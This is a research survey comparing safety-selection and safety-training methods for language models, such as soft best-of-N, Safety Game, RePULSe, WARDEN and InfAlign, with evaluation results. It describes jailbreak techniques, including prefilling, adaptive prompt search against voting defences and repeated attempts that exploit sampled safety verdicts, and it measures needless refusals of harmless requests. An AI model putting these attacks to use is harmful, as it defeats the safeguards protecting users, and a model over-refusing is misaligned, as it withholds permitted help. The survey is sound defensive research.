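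According to the Beaver scorers, all three token-level methods were less harmful than the fine-tuned model they started from, but also less helpful. ARGS scores partial responses with a scorer trained on complete ones. PARGS trains its scorer on partial responses, but assumes that each should have the same label as the complete response. CD-Q, which learns to predict the score a partial response will eventually get, did best of the three. Its responses became steadily less harmful as lambda rose.

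The best-of-20 results were less encouraging when GPT-4o-mini rated the responses from 1 to 10. Helpfulness and harmlessness stayed almost the same at all three values of lambda. Chittepu and colleagues point out that GPT-4o-mini's two ratings were strongly correlated, at 0.73 across methods and settings, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver scorers. They argue that both ratings measured general quality, so a gain in safety and a loss in helpfulness would cancel out.

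That explanation is plausible, but the ratings would look the same if the responses chosen at different lambdas hardly differed in harm. The Beaver evaluators also come from the research group behind BeaverTails, the dataset used to train LARA's scorers, so the evaluators and scorers may make the same mistakes. GPT-4o-mini is more independent of those scorers. Human ratings of the responses at each lambda could show which explanation is right, but the paper reports none.

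None of these tests involved a jailbreak or an attacker who knew of the defence, and the team did not count needless refusals. The helpfulness score would fall if the system refused harmless requests, but it would also fall if the answers became vaguer, and it might fall when the system correctly refused a harmful request. Many BeaverTails prompts ask for something harmful, so part of the helpfulness lost at a high lambda may be help that the system should withhold.

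### Limits on each response

A budget for average cost can miss rare but severe failures, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. If 95% of responses have a cost of −5 and the other 5% have a cost of 15, the average is −4, which satisfies the main budget in the Llama experiments.

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) sets a stricter target, which is to keep every response within a safety cost budget with probability one. Its method, InferenceGuard, tracks the total safety cost as the model writes. The paper reports the average helpfulness score, the average cost and a safety rate, the share of responses whose total cost is at most 10. A developer who cares about rare failures will learn more from the safety rate than from an average.

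The tests used two 7-billion-parameter models, Alpaca and the safety-tuned Beaver-v3. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, which is a safety-training dataset, not a jailbreak benchmark. The comparison methods included best-of-N and ARGS, which were designed to maximise reward without accounting for safety. Beating them on safety proves little, so the useful comparisons are with versions that add a safety penalty.

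Even a limit that holds for every response applies only to the cost model's rating. A stock refusal would probably satisfy it on any prompt, and the only penalty would be a lower helpfulness score. Over-refusal must therefore be inferred from that score, as with LARA.

### A separate mixture for each prompt

*Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2025) applies a risk limit to each prompt and uses no temperature. The system adds a safe fallback, such as a refusal, to the candidate responses, then measures how much more helpful and how much riskier each candidate is than the fallback. A linear program chooses the probability of returning each candidate to maximise the average gain in helpfulness while keeping the average extra risk at or below a cap.

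Suppose candidate A adds 2 points of helpfulness and 1 of risk, candidate B adds 3 and 4, and the average added risk is capped at 2. The best mixture returns A two-thirds of the time and B one-third of the time. It adds an average of 2 points of risk and 2.33 of helpfulness, compared with 2 of helpfulness for always returning A.

The linear program is closely related to LARA. At a lambda of 1/3, A and B have the same combined score, and the fallback scores lower. The linear program in effect sets the temperature to zero, finds a separate lambda for each prompt, and mixes the tied candidates so that the average risk meets the cap. LARA uses the same lambda for every prompt, so low cost on one prompt can offset high cost on another.

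Nguyen and Tran-Thanh regard the mixing as an advantage because a borderline response can still be returned if safer ones balance it. It is also a weakness for a defence, because in the example one user in three gets B, whose risk is twice the cap.

Their way of measuring risk makes this worse. In most of their tests, risk is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether a response is potentially harmful. Averaging these logarithms can hide large risks. Suppose the fallback has a 1% probability of being harmful, one candidate has 0.01% and another has 90%. An equal mixture of the two candidates has a slightly lower average log-risk than the fallback, so it passes a cap of zero extra risk, even though its average probability of harm is 45%. Averaging the probabilities themselves would prevent this.

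The system can provably tolerate errors in the risk scores if it lowers the cap by twice the largest possible error. If scores can be wrong by 0.5 and the intended cap is 0.5, the system must use a cap of −0.5, so any mixture it returns must score as safer than the fallback. The guarantee requires a limit on the error for every candidate, which is hard to establish when attackers look for wordings that produce wrong scores.

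The most relevant test used SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe instructions. Each comes with 16 responses that various language models wrote in advance, and people labelled each response as a refusal or as harmful compliance. The table gives the share of instructions for which each rule returned harmful compliance. The middle column shows the lowest rate among six rules that rank responses by likelihood, judged correctness or both.

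| Model doing the scoring | Most likely response | Best of the six ranking rules | Safety Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 30.8% | 27.2% | 5.1% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 33.5% | 29.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9% | 30.4% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.6% | 22.0% | 41.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 22.3% |

Safety Game was much safer with three models and much less safe with the other two. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh blame the failure with Llama-3.2-1B on poor risk scores, since the method recovered with a stronger scorer. With GPT-OSS-20B, returning the model's most probable response was the safest rule, although they describe the results as close to stonewalling.

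Raising the reference exponent alpha far enough has the same effect as always choosing the most likely candidate, so the "most likely response" column also shows the effect of a very high alpha. That rule almost eliminated harmful compliance with one model but allowed it about 30% of the time with the others. A high alpha therefore protects against harmful compliance only if refusals are already the model's most likely responses.

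Nguyen and Tran-Thanh used Llama Guard to rate the risk of every response, to separate the effect of the selection rule from the quality of the scores. They compared the linear program with a simpler rule that discards responses above a risk cutoff and returns the most helpful of the rest. The linear program returned a response that people had labelled safe for 419 of the 440 instructions. The simpler rule did so for 338 at the best cutoff they tried between 0.1 and 0.9.

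This large gap supports the paper's argument that developers should keep each risk score instead of reducing it to pass or fail. The paper says no cutoff could recover the extra safe responses, which had risk ratings between 0.1 and 0.5, but a cutoff above 0.5 lets all of them through. The loss must come from the next step, which picks the most helpful remaining response and ignores how risky it is. Soft best-of-N with separate safety and helpfulness scores would also keep using the risk ratings, so it might recover some of the same responses, but the paper doesn't test it.

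Safety Game gives more varied evidence on helpfulness than LARA does. For safe responses on SORRY-Bench, another language model rated how informative the refusal was, from 1 for a bare refusal to 3 for one that included an explanation or an alternative. Safety Game also tests for over-refusal on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary, harmless instructions, where its system did about as well as the other rules. The linear program loses its advantage there because all the candidates carry similarly low risk.

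The experiments on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, show a less visible drawback. In one version with a strict cap, the system fell back on its safe default for 38.1% of the questions with Llama-3.2-1B and 16.8% with Llama-3.1-8B. The accuracy score still rose, from 46.2% to 51.4% with the 1B model and from 47.7% to 50.4% with the 8B model. That score compares the wording of a response with reference answers, so it can improve while many users get no real answer.

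Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also varied the main settings of a version with a smoother penalty, again on TruthfulQA. Raising the risk tolerance from 0.1 to 100 changed accuracy by about one point for the smaller model and half a point for the larger one. They didn't repeat the sweep on SORRY-Bench, so the results don't show how risk tolerance affects harmful compliance.

The SORRY-Bench instructions were harmful, but no attacker was trying to defeat the system. The candidate responses were also fixed in advance, whereas a real adversarial prompt would change both which responses the model writes and how the scorer rates them.

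### Defences with a direct count of needless refusals

Researchers working on other kinds of defence more often count needless refusals directly. *TERM* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence that adjusts a model's internal activity while the model generates text. The paper varies three groups of settings, one group at a time, and reports both the share of attacks blocked and the over-refusal rate on XSTest. A study of tau could use the same design.

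One of TERM's settings controls how sharply the defence switches on, though it doesn't weight responses. As this setting rose from 5 to 40, the share of attacks blocked stayed between 97.5% and 99.0%, and over-refusal stayed between 1.2% and 2.8%. Over-refusal was highest at the gentlest setting, whereas gentler weighting reduced needless refusals in the single-scorer examples given earlier. This may be because a gradual switch is already partly on for harmless prompts, while soft weights bring the system back towards the unmodified model.

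If the test used all 250 safe prompts in XSTest, the range in over-refusal is between three and seven prompts. The team also kept the other settings at values that worked well. The results are good evidence that this setting needs little tuning near the chosen value, but weak evidence about values further away.

*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) tests more directly what selection adds. Its defence transfers one model's safety training to a specialist model, such as one for mathematics or medicine, by mixing their next-token scores. A language-model judge then chooses among candidates. With mixing but no judge, the system refused harmful requests as often or slightly more often, but it also refused 6.4 percentage points more of XSTest's safe prompts.

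In that system, choosing among candidates improved helpfulness, while the safety came from the mixing. A scorer's main purpose therefore need not be to find refusals. If training or another defence already makes the model refuse readily, selection may do more good by finding the safe answers among the refusals, which requires a scorer that rewards those answers.

*ALIGNBEAM* also shows why a test of ability can't replace a count of refusals. Adding the judge-free version of the defence to a specialist model lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on GSM8K (from 77.0% to 76.6%) and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Those scores don't reflect that version's extra needless refusals. The medical model had answered only 13.1% of the questions correctly without the defence, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Hong and colleagues found the reverse in a defence that severely reduced accuracy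 but added few refusals.

### Attacks on systems that choose among responses

*Saffron-1* (2025) tests selection under real jailbreaks. Llama 3 8B generated the responses, and a small version of Llama Guard scored them. In one attack, prefilling, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's response so that it begins by complying. This attack succeeded 89.7% of the time without a defence on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. Best-of-N and two methods that search through partial responses all reduced that rate. The paper's own search method reduced it the most, to 40.9%.

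The earlier mathematics would predict a high remaining rate for ordinary best-of-N, because prefilling makes refusals so rare among the candidates that even a perfect scorer will often have none to choose. The main comparison covers only attack success. Without results on harmless prompts, it can't show whether the scorer was recognising harm or just favouring refusals.

Other defences choose a response by voting: they make several copies of a prompt, alter each one slightly, run them all and follow the majority. In the ten-candidate example, exponential weighting on the safety score alone, at beta = 2, gave the two refusals a combined 93% chance of being returned. A majority vote would instead return one of the eight compliant responses. Voting has an advantage when the scorer makes a rare but large mistake, because an overrated response still counts as only one vote.

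*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests such a voting defence against a fixed attack, which adds a string of characters to the request, and against an adaptive attacker, who searches for prompts that defeat the defence. The defence was built to stop attacks like the fixed one, and it blocked every prompt in that attack. Results against the adaptive attacker varied by model. On one model, the attacker succeeded on 50% of the harmful behaviours, compared with 15% for an attacker facing the same model with no defence.

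That difference is partly because the search against the defence found prompts that were also stronger against the undefended model. When the researchers ran the same 100 prompts with and without the defence, 23 succeeded only with it and 12 only without it, a gap that could be due to chance. They suggest that if small changes to a prompt weaken the model's refusals, the model complies with most of the altered copies, and the vote then selects compliance. On a model that was easier to attack without the defence, voting still cut the attack success rate from 74% to 60% on the prompts designed to beat it.

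An attacker could target soft best-of-N in the same way, by searching for prompts that raise the total weight on harmful candidates. Neither the LARA tests nor the Safety Game tests included such an attacker.

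## Studies of temperature in training

Soft best-of-N applies exponential weights to finished responses and doesn't change the model. Developers can also apply the weights during training, so that the model becomes more likely to write the favoured responses. Once trained, the system needs only one response per prompt and no scorer. But the temperature's effect is then fixed in the model's parameters, so an operator can't change it between requests.

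Comparing training temperatures is also slow, because each value needs its own training run, which stored candidates can't replace. Published sweeps therefore tend to cover only a few values.

Some studies weight whole responses, as soft best-of-N does, while others weight training examples by similarity or loss. In the second case, the temperature determines which examples the model learns most from. A low temperature here doesn't directly favour refusals, and its effect on them is hard to predict without an experiment.

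### The KL penalty as a temperature

Developers commonly train chatbots to maximize the average score minus tau times the KL divergence from the original model, which is the same objective that produced the exponential weights. Ideal training would therefore give a model whose responses follow the distribution w, with the strength of the KL penalty, tau, as the temperature.

Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, studied what happens as this penalty shrinks. They trained a copy of Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and then for safety, using pairs of responses that people had ranked on both qualities. The safety stage aims for a distribution proportional to

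helpful model's probability × exp(safety score/tau)

where tau is a ratio of two settings, which they write as beta/lambda. The score is implicit in the ranked pairs, so this stage needs no separate scorer.

The team measured safety with 4,488 harmful requests in 66 categories and a classifier called MD-Judge. Models from earlier work were safe on average but weak in some categories, especially adult content. The only earlier model that was safe enough in every category was less helpful than the model it was built from.

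Lowering tau made the new models safer on adult content but often less helpful, as measured by how often GPT-4 preferred their responses to those of the starting model. Longer training also improved safety, though the gains often levelled off. Combining a very small tau with long training sometimes produced corrupted text. Soft best-of-N is much less likely to do this, because every candidate comes from the original model.

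### Moving along a trade-off and shifting it

Plotted by safety and helpfulness, models trained at different temperatures form a curve. Lowering tau moves the model along that curve, making it safer but less helpful. A better method shifts the whole curve, making models safer at the same level of helpfulness. In the ten-candidate example, raising beta was a move along the curve, while adding a helpfulness score shifted the curve itself.

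Tran and colleagues found that cleaning their training data had much the same effect as lowering tau. They removed 577 of 26,872 pairs, in which MD-Judge rated the supposedly safer response as clearly less safe. With all other settings unchanged, training on the cleaned data produced a much safer model, and that comparison alone would have suggested a real improvement. But when they compared models across many temperatures and lengths of training, those trained on the two datasets typically lay on the same trade-off curve.

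The team then investigated why strong safety training makes a model less helpful. They built 500 prompts out of random tokens and compared the model's logits (its raw scores for each possible next token) before and after the safety stage. The logits of tokens that often begin a refusal rose much more than those of other tokens, even though random text contains no harmful request. The increase was larger at lower values of tau. Removing nearly 2,000 training examples that began with such words didn't prevent the increase.

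Their correction needs no further training. For each of the first 20 positions in a response, they average the change in every token's logit over the random prompts, then subtract these averages during generation. This removes the part of the preference for refusal that is the same for every prompt and keeps the part that depends on what the user asked.

The ten-candidate example shows why this can shift the curve. Refusals led by 2 points on the adversarial prompt and by 1 on the harmless one. If they also led by 1 on random prompts, the correction would reduce the two leads to 1 and 0. Lowering tau would then increase refusals of the adversarial prompt but leave refusals of the harmless prompt at the original 10%. Adding a helpfulness score with gamma equal to beta had the same effect.

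For a model trained at a tau of 0.025, the correction raised the helpfulness win rate from 0.59 to 0.67, and safety remained high. It also greatly increased the rate at which models complied with harmless requests, but this is weaker evidence because the team measured compliance by searching for 53 stock refusal phrases, and the correction suppresses the tokens that begin such phrases. Some responses lost their negative opening but were still unhelpful.

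The correction acts during generation, so an operator could switch it off for particular requests, which isn't possible with the training temperature. Its weakness may be that it makes the model less likely to begin with a refusal, even when the prompt is adversarial. Many jailbreaks work by getting the model to begin with a few compliant words, and the correction could make that easier. The safety tests used a fixed set of harmful requests and didn't include prompts optimised against the corrected model.

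### Seeking out bad responses to suppress them

Ordinary training of this kind learns from responses that the model samples. As harmful responses become rare, the model seldom produces one, and training stops pushing their probability down directly. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, deal with this by reversing the sign in the exponential weights. Their method, RePULSe, gives each response a weight proportional to

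p(y|x) × exp(−beta × score)

so the lowest-scoring responses gain the most. Suppose a model gives a terrible response once in 1,000 attempts, with a score of −5, and its other responses all score 3. At beta = 0.5, the terrible response would account for about 5% of the weighted distribution, and at beta = 1 for about 75%. Training then lowers the probability of responses drawn from this distribution.

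Sampling from this distribution is difficult because the model itself would still produce the terrible response only about once in 1,000 attempts. RePULSe therefore trains a second language model to produce low-scoring responses, and divides each response's weight by the second model's probability of producing it. Developers need the same correction when they sample candidates at a changed token temperature. RePULSe combines the suppression with a normal training term that rewards high scores, to protect average quality.

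The paper uses the letter beta both for these weights and for the KL penalty in the normal term. Its two main experiments set the penalty, 1/beta, to 0.2 and 2. These values are the temperatures used in ordinary training. A separate hyperparameter controls how sharply RePULSe concentrates on bad responses.

Zhao and colleagues showed the mechanism most clearly in a tiny experiment. They had DistilGPT2, a very small model, complete "This man is a" with two tokens, so that they could calculate the total probability of a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary training cut this probability quickly and then made little further progress, while RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level with almost the same average score.

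The larger experiments used models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, trained on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. A response counted as bad if it scored below −5 in one experiment or −7 in the other. The team chose these thresholds after reading examples. On new prompts, RePULSe had a better trade-off between average performance and the chance of a bad response, but with the smaller model only where bad responses were already rare. The team gave all methods the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model.

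They also ran the GCG attack on ten prompts, counting an attack as successful if any of 1,000 responses fell below the threshold. RePULSe appeared to reduce the success rate, but ten hand-picked prompts are too few for a precise estimate.

In all of these larger tests, the same scorer was used to guide training and to identify bad responses, so part of the improvement could be score exploitation. Average performance was the average score minus the KL penalty, which doesn't show whether the models refused more harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues also report that with a weaker KL penalty, where training takes longer to settle, RePULSe performed much worse than ordinary methods that made twice as many updates.

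### A sweep over weights on training examples

*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* compares five temperatures for weighting harmful training examples. The method trains a model to move its internal representation of harmful content away from its original position, which makes the model less likely to comply with harmful requests. But harmless prompts that sound dangerous have similar representations, so the training makes the model refuse those too.

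The method gives less weight to harmful examples that resemble borderline harmless prompts. It averages the representations of 1,000 such prompts from OR-Bench and measures each harmful example's cosine similarity to that average. Within each batch, an example's weight is proportional to exp(−similarity/tau). A low tau concentrates training on the examples least like the harmless prompts, while a high tau weights all examples nearly equally.

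The table shows the results for two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The last row, calculated from the formula, gives the largest possible ratio between two weights in a batch.

| | Without weighting | Tau = 0.1 | Tau = 0.5 | Tau = 1 | Tau = 2 | Tau = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: attack success on HarmBench | 11.7% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 9.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama: over-refusal on OR-Bench | 75% | 78% | 63% | 58% | 55% | 70% |
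| Mistral: attack success on HarmBench | 11.3% | 16.7% | 17.1% | 23.8% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Mistral: over-refusal on OR-Bench | 50% | 36% | 45% | 32% | 21% | 30% |
| Largest ratio of weights | 1 | 485 million | 55 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

Raising tau from 0.1 to 2 on Llama steadily increases attack success and reduces over-refusal, as moving along a trade-off curve would. Both trends reverse between 2 and 4, and at 4 Llama is about as resistant to attack as it was at 0.1. Both trends also reverse for Mistral between 2 and 4, and its over-refusal rate rises between 0.1 and 0.5.

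The reversal at a tau of 4 is hard to attribute to the weights. Raising tau from 2 to 4 lowers the largest possible ratio between two examples' weights only from 2.7 to 1.6, and examples in a batch will usually differ by less than the maximum. Yet over-refusal on Llama rises by 16 points. The sweep reports one value for each setting, so variation between training runs could have caused the increase.

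At a temperature of 0.1, Llama refused more borderline prompts than it did without weighting. This also conflicts with the purpose of the method, because very sharp weights should reduce these refusals the most.

The published formula also creates a problem for comparing any of these settings with unweighted training. The weights in a batch already add up to one, but the formula then divides the weighted total by the batch size. With the experiments' batch size of four, equal weights would make the push away from harmful content only a quarter as strong as in unweighted training. If the code follows the formula, the method changes both the strength and the focus of the training, and the sweep can't separate their effects.

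### The exchange rate inside a combined score

The paper chooses tau by combining attack success and over-refusal into one score, where lower is better. By this score, the best tau is 1 for Llama and 4 for Mistral. On Llama, a tau of 1 is only slightly better than a tau of 2, at 23.74 against 23.83.

The paper describes the score as giving equal weight to safety and over-refusal. However, the scores in the sweep match a plain average of five rates, two for attack success and three for over-refusal, so over-refusal gets 60% of the weight. Recalculating with equal weights leaves the best temperatures unchanged, but on Mistral only temperatures 0.1 and 4 still beat unweighted training, while all of them do in the published scores.

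The paper also recommends giving safety 70% to 90% of the weight in high-risk uses such as healthcare, and 30% to 50% in tools such as coding assistants. These weights change how much each of the two errors counts, so the best temperature in the paper's own sweep depends on which weight is applied. On Llama, the best tau is 2 when safety has 30% of the weight, 1 at 50% or 70%, and 4 at 90%. On Mistral, unweighted training beats every temperature once safety has 70% of the weight.

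The complete method also trains the model to refuse after the first few words of a harmful response, so that it learns to use more context before refusing. With both changes, average attack success on Llama fell from 13.7% to 8.6% and average over-refusal from 40.3% to 25.4%. On Mistral, attack success fell from 46.1% to 12.2%, while over-refusal rose from 13.5% to 21.0%. On a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, neither rate changed by much more than a percentage point.

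Some of Llama's gain in helpfulness may come from familiarity with OR-Bench, the source of both the borderline prompts used in training and one of the tests. Familiarity can't explain all of the gain, because over-refusal also fell on FalseReject, a separate test set, from 44.4% to 24.8%. On a third set, PHTest, over-refusal rose slightly, from 11.3% to 12.3%.

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different threat. When a company lets customers fine-tune its model, harmful examples in a customer's data can undo the model's safety training. Antibody weights the examples in a batch, giving little weight to an example if a stock refusal is much more likely under the model than the customer's answer. In a test with mathematics problems and 20% harmful data, adding these weights to a more robust form of safety training reduced harmful responses from 13.0% to 4.4%, but also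 lowered accuracy from 16.0% to 13.8%. The complete method produced 1.2% harmful responses and 15.1% accuracy. These results concern poisoned training data and are not evidence about adversarial prompts.

### Weighting the attacks that work best

In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) weight examples by how badly the model handles them. They build on adversarial training, in which an algorithm attacks the model during training and the model learns to resist. To save computation, the attacks alter the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model instead of searching for new wording. Each attack produces a loss, which is higher when the model is closer to complying. Standard methods average the losses, so a few very effective attacks can have little influence on training.

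The team's method, WARDEN, weights each example in proportion to

exp(loss/(lambda + kappa))

Kappa is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, so lambda + kappa is equivalent to tau. A small lambda concentrates training on the most successful attacks.

WARDEN can derive lambda from epsilon, a limit on the KL divergence between the weights and equal weights, so developers don't have to guess it. LARA finds the penalty weight that enforces a cost budget in much the same way.

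For example, suppose a batch has four attacks with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. Under equal weighting, the hardest attack gets 25% of the total weight. Its share can rise to about 46% with an epsilon of 0.1 and about 73% with an epsilon of 0.5. The 46% share corresponds to a lambda + kappa of about 2.2. If the gap between the losses doubled, the same epsilon would give the same weights, and lambda + kappa would double. Setting epsilon therefore avoids the problem that the same temperature gives different weights when the losses are on a different scale.

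Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of setting lambda on Mistral-7B, using a base method called CAPO. Average attack success was 53.6% with lambda fixed at 5, 36.9% when lambda started at 5 and changed gradually with the model, and 20.6% when the algorithm recalculated it for every batch. The recalculated lambda soon fell to low values, so training focused more sharply on the hardest attacks.

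When the team varied epsilon, attack success was lowest at about 0.1. It rose again at higher values, which make the weighting sharper, perhaps because a few extreme examples came to dominate training.

CAPO without reweighting had an attack success rate of 44.1%. A fixed lambda of 5 did worse than both this and the sharper weights that did best, which is puzzling because it should give weights between equal ones and those sharper ones. Noise may explain part of this, as the tests used only 40 HarmBench requests. With that many requests, the standard error for a single type of attack with a true success rate of 20% would be 6.3 points.

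The next table compares models before and after adding WARDEN. Attack success is an average over plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The last column gives performance on 40 simple harmless queries, where a low figure suggests over-refusal. CAT and MixAT are other forms of adversarial training.

| Model and base method | How WARDEN sets lambda | Attack success, before / after | Harmless queries, before / after |
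|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | Recalculated | 44.1% / 20.6% | 97.5% / 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | Recalculated | 22.6% / 12.1% | 97.5% / 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | Learned gradually | 6.3% / 0% | 100% / 65% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | Recalculated | 6.3% / 4.5% | 100% / 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | Learned gradually | 3.1% / 1.3% | 90% / 100% |

WARDEN halved attack success on Mistral with little loss in performance. It cut attack success by a similar proportion on Zephyr, but the model then failed on more than half of the harmless queries, even though its scores on general knowledge and science questions fell by less than three points.

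CAPO trains without harmless examples, and WARDEN's weights depend only on losses from harmful prompts, so neither provides a training signal when the model starts to refuse ordinary requests. CAT does include harmless examples, but the Llama result shows that they don't always prevent this problem. The problem also doesn't always occur without them. On Llama-2-7B, CAPO with WARDEN scored 97.5% on harmless queries, compared with 85% for CAPO alone, and attack success stayed close to zero.

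## Tests with repeated attempts and changed sampling settings

Most of the attack success rates given so far are based on one response per prompt. But an attacker who gets a refusal can send the request again, and a system whose responses are partly random may then comply.

### What one attempt hides

If each attempt has probability p of producing a harmful response, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful response in K attempts is

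1 − (1 − p)^K

A failure rate of 1% per attempt gives about a 10% chance of at least one failure in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. To keep that chance below 5% over 100 attempts, a developer needs a failure rate of about 0.05% per attempt. Showing with 95% confidence that a prompt meets this standard would take nearly 6,000 attempts without a failure.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time. Using the average failure rate of a whole test set usually gives too high a result, because some prompts fail often and others hardly ever. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each prompt its own unknown failure probability, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If the average is 1% and the distribution is Beta(0.1, 9.9), which puts most prompts close to zero, an attacker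 with 100 attempts would succeed on about 22% of prompts, compared with 63% if every prompt had a failure rate of exactly 1%.

A rate for one attempt and a rate for 100 attempts measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken comparing the two to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

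*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an example in which changing the protocol reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna. Under their original protocols, the attacks succeeded on 32% and 64% of requests. The weaker attack's rate rose to 66% with five responses per request instead of one, and the stronger attack's rate fell to 16% with one search instead of five parallel ones. The paper cautions that the number of responses may not explain the whole change, because a single search also explores fewer prompts. It recommends reporting success at several numbers of attempts.

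### Soft and hard selection

In the earlier example with ten candidates, the compliant responses to the adversarial prompt had a combined weight of 0.068 at beta = 2. If every attempt had the same mix of candidates, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of getting a harmful response within ten attempts. If each attempt instead uses ten random candidates, the system complies about 18% of the time, and the attacker's chance over ten attempts rises to 86%.

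Ordinary best-of-N has no randomness in its final choice, so it would return a refusal every time if given the same ten candidates. But each attempt normally produces new candidates, and about 11% of the sets contain no refusal. Hard selection is safer than soft selection in this example, but over ten attempts the attacker would still get at least one set without a refusal 68% of the time.

If the scorer prefers some harmful responses to every safe one, hard selection can be much worse. In the safety hacking that Wachi and colleagues describe, one such response among the N candidates is enough, so a single request in effect gives N attempts. Softer selection lowers the risk per request, but an attacker can make up for that by sending more requests. If softening cut the risk per request from 63% to 5%, the chance of at least one harmful response over 20 requests would still be 64%. The limit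 that Wachi and colleagues prove for reweighted responses applies to a single returned response, so the risk it allows adds up over repeated requests.

Raising beta reduces the residual weight on harmful responses but causes more needless refusals. Suppose every set of candidates has the average mix from the example. Keeping the attacker's total chance of success at 5% requires a beta of about 2.2 for one attempt and 4.5 for 100 attempts. This increase in beta would raise the refusal rate for the harmless prompt from 49% to 91%. Adding a helpfulness score avoids the extra refusals. With beta and gamma both at 9, the risk over 100 attempts is just under 5%, and the system refuses the harmless prompt 10% of the time.

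Those figures assume that refusals are always available and that the scores are right. For a more realistic estimate, a developer can use the stored candidates from the temperature search, which already give each prompt's p. The developer should convert each p to 1 − (1 − p)^K before averaging over prompts, because averaging first would repeat the error described above. Each prompt also needs a large enough pool, because 50 candidates will often include no example of a harmful response that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts.

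### Training against the worst response

A developer can also train a model to account for repeated attempts. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an attacker draws N responses and keeps the worst one. The paper first appeared in December 2024 and was published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

The tests measure success by a worst-of-N win rate. The trained model and the original model each write N responses to the same prompt, and a judge compares the worst response from each. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins, so a model unchanged by training would score 50%.

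The method begins by converting each score to a percentile, u, among 100 responses that the original model wrote to the same prompt. It then applies an exponential transformation, which for this kind of attacker is

new score = −exp(t × u), with t below zero

With t = −10, moving a response from the bottom to the 10th percentile raises its new score by 0.63, while moving it from the 50th to the 60th raises it by only 0.004. Ordinary training with a KL penalty then uses the new scores, so it rewards the model much more for avoiding its worst responses than for improving average ones.

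The transformation has a large effect on the ideal weights, which multiply the probability of each response. At a tau of 0.2 with untransformed percentiles, the worst response gets less than 1% of the best response's weight, and the median response gets 8%. The transformation leaves the worst response's share unchanged but raises the median response's share to 97%. The model then becomes much less likely to give its worst responses and otherwise keeps most of its ordinary behaviour.

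Balashankar and colleagues could choose t without training a model for each value. If no two responses have the same score, the original model's percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1, whatever the model or scorer. Let F(u) be the share of the trained model's responses that fall below percentile u. The worst-of-N win rate is then

N × the integral from 0 to 1 of (1 − F(u))^N × (1 − u)^(N−1) du

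F depends only on t and tau. For each t, the team varied tau and plotted the win rate against the KL divergence from the original model, looking for the t with the highest win rate at a given divergence. Setting t to −5 was almost as good as the best transformation they could find numerically for worst-of-2, and −10 was almost as good for worst-of-4. A steeper transformation suits more attempts because the worst response tends to rank lower when there are more of them. The original model's worst response is at the 33rd percentile on average with two attempts and the 20th with four.

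Balashankar and colleagues tested the prediction by training PaLM-2 S, a Google model, on a public dataset of conversations that people had compared for harmlessness. The transformed scores gave a worst-of-N win rate up to 5% higher than the best existing method's, and −10 again performed best.

The result supports the method but doesn't measure attack success, since the worst response can improve and still be harmful. A larger PaLM-2 model judged the responses, and it agreed with human preferences on harmlessness only about 77% of the time. The team trained separate models for helpfulness, so the experiment doesn't show how the harmlessness training affected needless refusals. A developer could apply the same transformation to the scores in soft best-of-N, but the paper doesn't test that.

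### Sampled and fixed safety verdicts

Some later papers measure how repeated attempts affect existing defences instead of training against those attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) examines defences that ask a language model whether a request is harmful. If that model samples its verdict, an attacker who repeats a harmful request may eventually get it judged harmless.

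Suppose one safety check fails on a random 2% of attempts, while another always fails on the same 2% of requests. Both stop 98% of single attempts. After 100 attempts per request, the random check has failed at least once on 87% of requests, while the fixed check has still failed on 2%.

The team tested 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench and drew 100 responses for each, using the same adversarial prompt every time. They counted a behaviour as broken if GPT-5 mini judged at least one of the 100 responses harmful. The next table gives the number of broken behaviours, first at a token sampling temperature of 1 and then at 0.

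| Defence | Source of the verdict | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96 / 83 | 97 / 74 | 98 / 86 | 95 / 81 |
| SAGE | Same model, while answering | 59 / 16 | 12 / 0 | 17 / 1 | 25 / 14 |
| LLM Self Defense | Same model, separate call | 88 / 43 | 58 / 31 | 97 / 77 | not tested |
| SelfDefend | Separate model, fixed at temperature 0 | 21 / 13 | 21 / 17 | 20 / 16 | 18 / 15 |
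| Llama Guard | Separate classifier | 9 / 6 | 10 / 9 | 9 / 7 | not tested |

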